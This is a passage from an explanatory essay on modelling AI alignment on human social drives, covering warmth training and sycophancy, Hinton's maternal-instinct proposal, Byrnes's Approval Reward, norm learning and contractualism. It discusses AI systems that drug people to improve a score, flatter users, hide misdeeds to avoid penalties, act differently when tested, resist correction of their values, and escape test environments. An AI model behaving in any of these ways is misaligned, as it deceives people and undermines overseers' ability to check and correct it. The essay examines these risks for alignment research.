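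People have milder versions of these temptations. Byrnes points out that sympathy gives us some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes, and he mentions lobotomies as a historical case. Other motives usually outweigh this one, especially the wish not to be someone others would condemn.

An artificial agent would act on such a motive only if several conditions held together. Its objective would have to score how people feel and give too little weight to what they want. The agent would need access to the drug or some other means, and would have to discover through training or planning that using it raises its score. Any safeguards would have to fail to stop it, and the gain would have to outweigh any penalty or risk of being caught. The first condition is easy to meet by accident, because distress is simpler to measure than a person's considered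 wishes. The others depend on how capable the agent is and how closely people supervise it. Present household robots are far from meeting them, but an AI system that ran a hospital ward would have the means.

An objective based on people's wishes handles the simplest cases. In cooperative IRL, if a woman does not want the drug, her reward function penalizes giving it to her. But the theory assumes that her reward function never changes, so it does not cover a robot that could change what she wants by persuading or drugging her.

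### Training language models to sound warm

Language models can also learn to talk like sympathetic people without gaining any of their concern. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how training for warmth affects a model's answers. They first reported the result in a preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

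Researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies. They instructed it to validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend, while preserving every fact. They then trained five models on the warmer replies, from a Llama model with 8 billion weights to GPT-4o, and asked the original and warm versions the same questions.

The warm versions made more mistakes on every type of question. Error rates rose by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages and may describe particular models and conditions.

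The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when it expressed admiration for the model. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a user says he thinks Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model tells him Hitler died in Berlin, while the warm one says that many people believe in the escape and that declassified documents support the idea.

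Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Most importantly, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, which suggests that warmth caused the extra errors.

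Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, challenge this conclusion. They trained three small models on about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues had used, taken from the same source. They also added a control the earlier study lacked, in which they left the original replies unchanged. The table gives the three models' average percentage of correct answers on tests based on the same question sets as in the earlier study.

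| Test | Before training | Ordinary replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 64 | 59 | 59 |
| Common misconceptions | 76 | 69 | 71 |
| Trivia | 56 | 49 | 50 |

On these tests, training on ordinary replies did as much damage as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the mismatch between casual conversations and test questions. Their result is hard to reconcile with that of the cold versions, which learned from the same kind of conversation and lost almost nothing. Perhaps rewriting the replies to be concise and direct offset the damage from the conversations. A study that trained the same models on ordinary, cold and warm replies could settle this.

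The challenge is weaker on sycophancy because the three models in Shi and colleagues' test already sided with the user about 95% of the time before any training, so warmth could hardly make them worse. Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set that matched the tests more closely, with either warm replies throughout or a tone that suited each topic. With this set, uniform warmth caused little or no loss of accuracy on trivia for the Llama model. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, it lowered the honesty scores of all three models, from 50% to 27%, 31% to 22% and 68% to 55%. With the tone adapted to the topic, the scores were 42%, 51% and 62%. Training on unsuitable conversations therefore seems to explain part of the lost accuracy, but warmth that doesn't suit the topic still makes models less honest.

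Other work suggests that the effect depends on the model and the data. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 models agreeable and disagreeable characters to play. Some models were much more sycophantic when playing the agreeable characters, but others were not. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also weakened some small models' refusals of harmful requests, but that training on calm, warm replies to difficult users could avoid this. Models also flatter people without special training. A review, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), describes a study in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

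Neither the rewritten replies nor the tests measured whether a model gave any weight to the user's welfare. A person who cared about a sad friend would still correct the friend's false belief about a medicine. Bloom describes a relative with cancer who valued doctors who took the time to understand him, but got the most from those who stayed calm when he was anxious. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on replies of this kind, such as a skilled therapist's honest disagreement.

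### Which human feelings could an AI system share?

A model trained on sympathetic replies can output "I know how much a burn hurts" even though it has no skin. Persson and Savulescu argue that people can only empathise properly with a pain if they have felt something similar. If that is right, a system without a body could not empathise with most of what people suffer. Prinz disagrees that understanding requires similar experience, since people can know that a bat uses sonar without imagining what sonar is like. Brain scans of patients born unable to feel pain give reason to doubt the strict version of Persson and Savulescu's claim.

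An AI system can have states that serve the same function as human feelings, whether or not it feels anything. The closest match is probably disappointment. In temporal-difference learning, the agent computes a negative error whenever things turn out worse than it predicted, roughly as when a person's plans fall through. Even this match is limited, because most language models no longer compute such errors once they are released.

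Hunger has a counterpart in a robot's battery level, and Yoshida and Man's agents show that a designer can build on this similarity. But a robot with a flat battery works again once someone charges it, while a person who starves does not recover. A robot that judged human starvation by its own case would treat it as an inconvenience. Pain has a partial counterpart in damage sensors, although a robot's owner can quickly replace a broken arm.

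Differences in circumstances matter as much as differences in bodies. A company can copy an AI model, pause it for a month or run thousands of instances at once, so when a single conversation ends, the model loses little or nothing of what a person loses by dying. A system that assumed people were like itself might therefore see no great harm in pausing a person. Loneliness and grief depend on lasting ties to particular people, and a model that starts each conversation with no memory of the last has no such ties.

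An agent that relied on its own states to understand people would respond best to failed plans and low supplies, and badly to bereavement or fear of death, because it has no similar states. A designer could still make the agent give weight to grief, since concern for a person does not require feeling what they feel. But the agent would have to learn how bad grief is from what bereaved people say and do, which could mislead it because many of them say they are fine.

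## Care-giving, approval and social norms as other models for alignment

Bloom prefers compassion to shared feeling. A robot that gave weight to a widow's grief without grieving itself would have something like that compassion. Researchers have also proposed modelling alignment on parental care, the wish for approval, social norms or the search for terms that everyone could accept.

### Compassion without shared distress

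In a 2016 review of definitions of compassion, Clara Strauss and colleagues listed emotional resonance as one component and the ability to tolerate the discomfort it brings as another. Singer's participants might have become more altruistic after compassion training only because they felt less of this discomfort. *Compassion Training Alters Altruism and Neural Responses to Suffering* (Weng, Fox and colleagues, 2013) included a control for this. One group practised compassion for two weeks, while another practised reinterpreting upsetting events so as to feel less bad about them. The compassion group then spent more of their own money than the other group to help a stranger whom another player had treated unfairly. Reduced discomfort therefore does not seem to explain the whole effect, though the study had only about 40 participants.

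Compassion may be easier to build than shared distress. The agents of Albarracin and colleagues already have a simple version, because they give weight to a partner's payoff without any internal state that resembles the partner's. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) proposed "boundless care" as one of four principles for language models in *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*. Prompts based on these principles made GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cooperate more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though this is weak evidence about what it would do unprompted.

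Compassion also leaves open what counts as helping. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) expects a powerful AI with sympathy alone to maximise people's pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Care-giving is attractive as a model partly because a good parent wants more for a child than pleasure.

### AI as a mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that developers give AI "maternal instincts". He argued that any smart agent will soon try to stay alive and gain more control, so people cannot rely on dominating it. In *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Dupré quotes him as saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." His only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby with its mother.

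Hinton has since stated the aim more exactly, telling a Toronto conference in 2026 that "We need to make them care more about us than they do about themselves", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. For an agent whose objective weights people's interests by λ and its own by 1 − λ, this means a λ above 0.5. He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

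A superintelligent system might be able to rewrite its own code, so Hinton also needs to explain why it would not delete the instinct. At the Starmus festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, he argued that a mother may wish she could sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer (ABC Color, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, 2026).

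Suppose an AI would gain 2 points by deleting its concern for people, and people would lose 10. The AI judges the deletion by its current objective, which gives weight λ to people's points and 1 − λ to its own. At λ = 0.6, the deletion is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 10 = −5.2, so the AI keeps its concern. At λ = 0.1, the deletion is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, so the AI deletes its concern. The break-even point is λ = 1/6.

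The argument that an AI would choose to keep its care-giving instinct is sound if the AI cares about what happens to people. It fails if the AI only dislikes hearing them cry, because deleting the instinct would end the dislike. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people would also have the same reason to keep that idea, and to resist anyone who tried to correct it.

Nobody has specified this instinct as an algorithm or tested it. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligent system put human safety first. Testing for the instinct would also be hard, because an AI that recognises a test may behave differently during it. At Starmus, Hinton compared this problem to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

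### Is the analogy any good?

Dupré objects that science does not support a maternal instinct that switches on at birth. Pregnancy and parenthood change the brain, but many women feel no immediate bond with their baby, and the bond often grows over time. Dupré cites the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that men constructed the idea of a ready-made instinct over decades. This objection counts more against the term "maternal instinct" than against the proposal. Parents come to care deeply for their children, and if they learn to do so partly through contact, a designer might look for training that produces care instead of a built-in module for it. Hinton mentioned that social pressure also keeps mothers caring, but that makes the model harder to copy, because a superintelligence might have no equals whose opinions mattered to it.

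The relationship itself is a more serious problem. A baby can summon its mother by crying, but it can't refuse a bath or choose where the family lives. Children also grow up and run their own lives, whereas Hinton's slides in Toronto described humans reaching "their full but rather limited potential". A mother may also fight other people's children for the sake of her own, and that partiality is worrying in an AI that belongs to one company or country.

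Hinton answers that people will not have the option of staying in charge. Egan (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI* that in August 2026, after AI agents had escaped their test environments, Hinton said humans would not be able to keep control of such systems just by outthinking them. This is a reason to prefer a caring superintelligence to an indifferent one, but it does not justify building either. Hinton has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

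Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, prefers to keep people in charge. He replied to Hinton in 2025 that he had proposed something similar for years. His AI systems could act only to complete objectives that people give them, within fixed guardrails that would include empathy and submission to humans. In such a system, a planner predicts the results of each possible plan and a fixed module scores them. To score empathy, the designer still has to find something in the system's learned predictions that reliably represents a person's welfare. The two guardrails can also conflict. If the owner orders the robot to leave the cat in the cupboard, the robot would have to disobey to let the cat out.

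Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that developers aim for AI that cares about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier than making it care about humans alone, because the AI would be sentient too and might understand others with the same circuits it uses for itself. This is close to Millidge's argument, and Byrnes's objection about unlearning applies to it. Patel also objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs. If 8 billion people shared the world with 8 trillion sentient AIs and each counted equally, people would have about 0.1% of the weight. Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best one.

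### The wish to be well thought of

People are considerate partly because they care about others and partly because they want others to think well of them. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes calls the source of this second motive Approval Reward and attributes it to the circuit he proposed for sympathy. You receive a reward when a friend seems pleased with you and a penalty when the friend seems displeased. The effect is strongest with people you like and admire, which is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

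People can also get a weaker form of this reward by imagining what an admired friend would think. Byrnes would not be surprised if many people did this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and he identifies the result with pride. It could explain how people follow norms when nobody is watching, and also how they can be patient. Someone saving for a car gives up money now, but from the first day she can enjoy being the kind of person who saves.

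Nearly all ordinary RL rewards, by contrast, depend only on what an agent visibly does, so a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught, as Byrnes explains in *Reward Function Design* (2025). Suppose a robot can gain 2 points by taking a shortcut that breaks a vase, and then hide the pieces. Its owner finds out one time in ten and imposes a penalty of 10. The shortcut is worth 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1 point on average, so training teaches the robot to break vases and hide the pieces.

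Now suppose the reward function can read the robot's plans and subtracts 3 points whenever a plan includes something the owner would dislike. The shortcut is then worth −2, and still only −1 if the owner has no chance of finding out. Approval Reward is meant to work like this. The weak point is reading the plans, because a robot might learn to represent vases in a way the reward function doesn't recognise.

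Some animal research supports the idea that brains reward things they compute internally. An essay in Asterisk cites young songbirds, whose dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches their memory of a tutor's song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. So reward can depend on an internal comparison and on the social setting, but this falls well short of evidence for a circuit that rewards approval. The essay supports Byrnes's general theory but calls its details far from validated.

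A commenter on *Social drives 2* doubted that approval could explain why people punish others for breaking norms. If I punish a liar to show my friends that I value honesty, they must already know that people punish what they dislike. Approval could keep such a custom going, but something else had to start it. Byrnes replied that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, as when Alice wants pizza for dinner and her sister pushes for sushi. Everyone then learns that anger at someone's behaviour is a sign of disliking it. After that, Carol can impress Doris, who loves honesty, by getting angry at a liar. The commenter found this plausible, but Byrnes has not yet explained how the brain switches from treating someone as a friend to treating them as an enemy.

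### From approval to flattery

Byrnes is interested in Approval Reward mainly because it might restrain a future RL agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do the kinds of intellectual work people do. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he argues that deference and respect for norms seem natural to us because we have this reward, and that RL agents will lack it unless programmers put it in. Language models do show some of this behaviour, since they learned by imitating people. Researchers disagree about whether it will last as the models become more powerful, and Byrnes takes no side.

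No one has built such a system, but he sketched a way to do it in 2026. The AI would need concepts of human emotions that programmers can find and label. It would have to apply them when it notices or thinks about a person, and those thoughts would have to trigger the reward, which the AI would learn from videos and from conversations in which people react to its work. Programmers could choose whose approval counts.

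The same reward that makes people helpful also makes them take credit, hide problems and flatter the powerful. It even rewards powerful people for surrounding themselves with flatterers. Byrnes expects an AI to behave the same way if it simply seeks the approval of a person, say Hugh. Hugh approves whenever the AI seems honest, so seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. An AI with enough power could even alter people's brains so that they adored it.

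Byrnes therefore prefers a route to pride that starts with what someone already enjoys. A man might become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, but he might also start by loving wine, come to admire others who love it, and then take pride in being like them. Similarly, an AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding might come to take pride in explaining things truthfully. Byrnes believes his own scrupulous honesty developed this way. He acknowledges that the plan looks convoluted, and one person's account of his own character is weak evidence for it.

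The main worry is that these social motives might fail in an AI far more powerful than people. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught. A superintelligence might know that nobody could catch it, and then the desire for approval might restrain it no more than a visible penalty would. Byrnes replies that people also try to live up to figures who can't catch them, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. He adds that he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but hardly worries about annoying people when he is sure he is right. This suggests that he cares about being honest and not only about his reputation.

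The reply shows that some motives of this kind go beyond the fear of being caught. But people who take pride in their honesty still live among others who can check on them, and history has few reassuring examples of people whom no one could check. Byrnes concludes that a robust version is possible but would not come about automatically. In the comments on *6 reasons*, he says he has "strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work on AGI".

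### Learning a group's norms from its behaviour

Approval can make an agent follow norms, but which norms it follows depends on who is around it. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, give the common definition of social norms as rules about which behaviours a community considers appropriate, permissible or obligatory. According to *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, people pick up the norms around them, comply with them and punish those who don't. Many researchers think that humans inherit special mental machinery for this. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues for a cultural evolutionary explanation instead. If she is right, an AI might be able to learn norms without a special module.

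In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent could learn how generous a group of people is by watching them. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a version of the video game Overcooked. Each player cooked onion soup in one half of a kitchen and earned 10 points per bowl. In the first of three one-minute rounds, the participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other player had to walk a long way to fetch theirs. Participants could help by putting an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this took time away from their own cooking. They did not know that the other player was a computer program.

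In this round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup on average and White participants 0.14. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each group from 2,958 short recordings of what players did after picking up an onion. The player gave the onion away in 476 of them. The reward function for the Latino group assigned a higher value to an onion in the other player's hands. In six new kitchen layouts, with no further training, the agent trained on Latino players always placed a higher relative value on sharing.

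The researchers then moved the agents to a task with money instead of onions. At each step, the agent could keep its savings or give 1 unit to a poorer agent. Both had to pay expenses of 1 or 2 units per step, and having no money brought a penalty of 1. The agent earned 1 point per step for having money, plus a bonus if the other agent had some. The bonus came from the Overcooked results and was 0.27 (λ of about 0.21) for the agent trained on Latino players and 0.08 (λ of about 0.07) for the one trained on White players.

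An agent that goes broke loses 2 points, the missed reward plus the penalty. If only the next step counts, a gift that keeps the other agent solvent is therefore worthwhile when its chance of leaving the giver broke is below 13.5% for the first agent and 4% for the second. Over 100 episodes of 100 steps, the first agent did donate more often. Both agents tended to give when they had plenty and the other had run out.

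The study shows that a learned weight can carry over to a new task once someone has matched up the features. This transfer is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers decided by hand that "the other agent has an onion" should become "the other agent has the resource", and a person from either group would have to make that step alone. They also did not ask people to play the donation game, so nobody knows whether Latino and White participants would differ in it as the agents did.

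### Whose norms should an agent learn?

The two groups differed in more than culture. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino ones, and the researchers note that gender and political leaning may have affected sharing. Within each group, the standard deviation was more than twice the gap between the two groups' averages, so many White participants shared more than many Latino ones. Most of us would call it stereotyping if an agent treated a person according to the group average, and the agent would often be wrong about that person.

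Generosity also changed quickly. In the second round, the participants had the inconvenient side of the kitchen, and the program helped half of them. Those it helped shared significantly more in the third round than they had in the first, while the others did not. An agent trained on the first round would have missed this change. Sharing also cost the participants no money, because their pay did not depend on the score. Oliveira and colleagues also cite a finding that Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when it was described in terms of a local tradition of gifts. A group's apparent values may partly be responses to one situation.

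Even a perfect record of a group's behaviour would not settle how an agent should behave. An agent that learns generosity from its neighbours can also learn prejudice from them, as children do. Oliveira and colleagues suggest filters to block discriminatory or illegal behaviour, but then the people who write the filters, rather than the community, decide which norms count. A robot that moved between two households with different habits would need another rule for choosing whose habits to follow.

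### Asking what people would accept

Contractualism, a family of theories in moral philosophy, offers such a rule. It judges an action by whether the people affected could agree to it, or to a principle that allows it. Some cognitive scientists think that people often reason this way. In *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems do the same. Real negotiation is slow, so the system would use shortcuts. It would follow an existing rule in familiar cases and spend more effort working out what the people affected would agree to in unusual or important ones.

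Suppose a robot's owner wants it to vacuum at six in the morning, which would benefit her by 5 units but harm her flatmate by 4 because of the noise. A robot that added up preferences would start vacuuming. A contractualist robot would look for an arrangement both could accept over time, such as no noise before eight. It also would not give people the drug that makes them permanently content, at least if they would reject it beforehand, because their satisfaction afterwards does not count as agreement.

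*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case against aligning AI to preferences. It argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that people cannot always rank all their options on one scale. A woman torn between caring for her father and taking a job abroad may have no underlying ranking of the two for a robot to infer, however long it watches her. The paper proposes that an AI meet standards suited to its role, as we expect of a doctor or a teacher, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

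People negotiate according to their preferences, so preferences still influence the agreement. But they enter it as claims that others can question, and the robot does not have to maximise their sum. Unequal bargaining power is a harder problem. Someone who needs a job may accept terms that she would refuse if she had savings, and an AI that accurately predicted her consent would reproduce the unfairness. The AI could instead predict what she would accept under fair conditions, but somebody would have to decide which conditions are fair.

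Researchers have tested only small parts of this approach. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked language models when people would find it acceptable to break a rule, such as the rule against cutting in line. The models predicted people's judgements better when a prompt took them through questions about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose. Those models are now old, and predicting a judgement is easier than acting on it when the AI's own task is at stake. An AI that imagines both sides of a negotiation could also imagine that people would agree to whatever suits the AI.

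A cat cannot negotiate, so an agreement among people protects it only if one of them argues for its interests. In his plan for AGI, Byrnes similarly leans towards an AI that cares specifically about people and treats animals well to the extent that people want it to. He thinks people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice from them.
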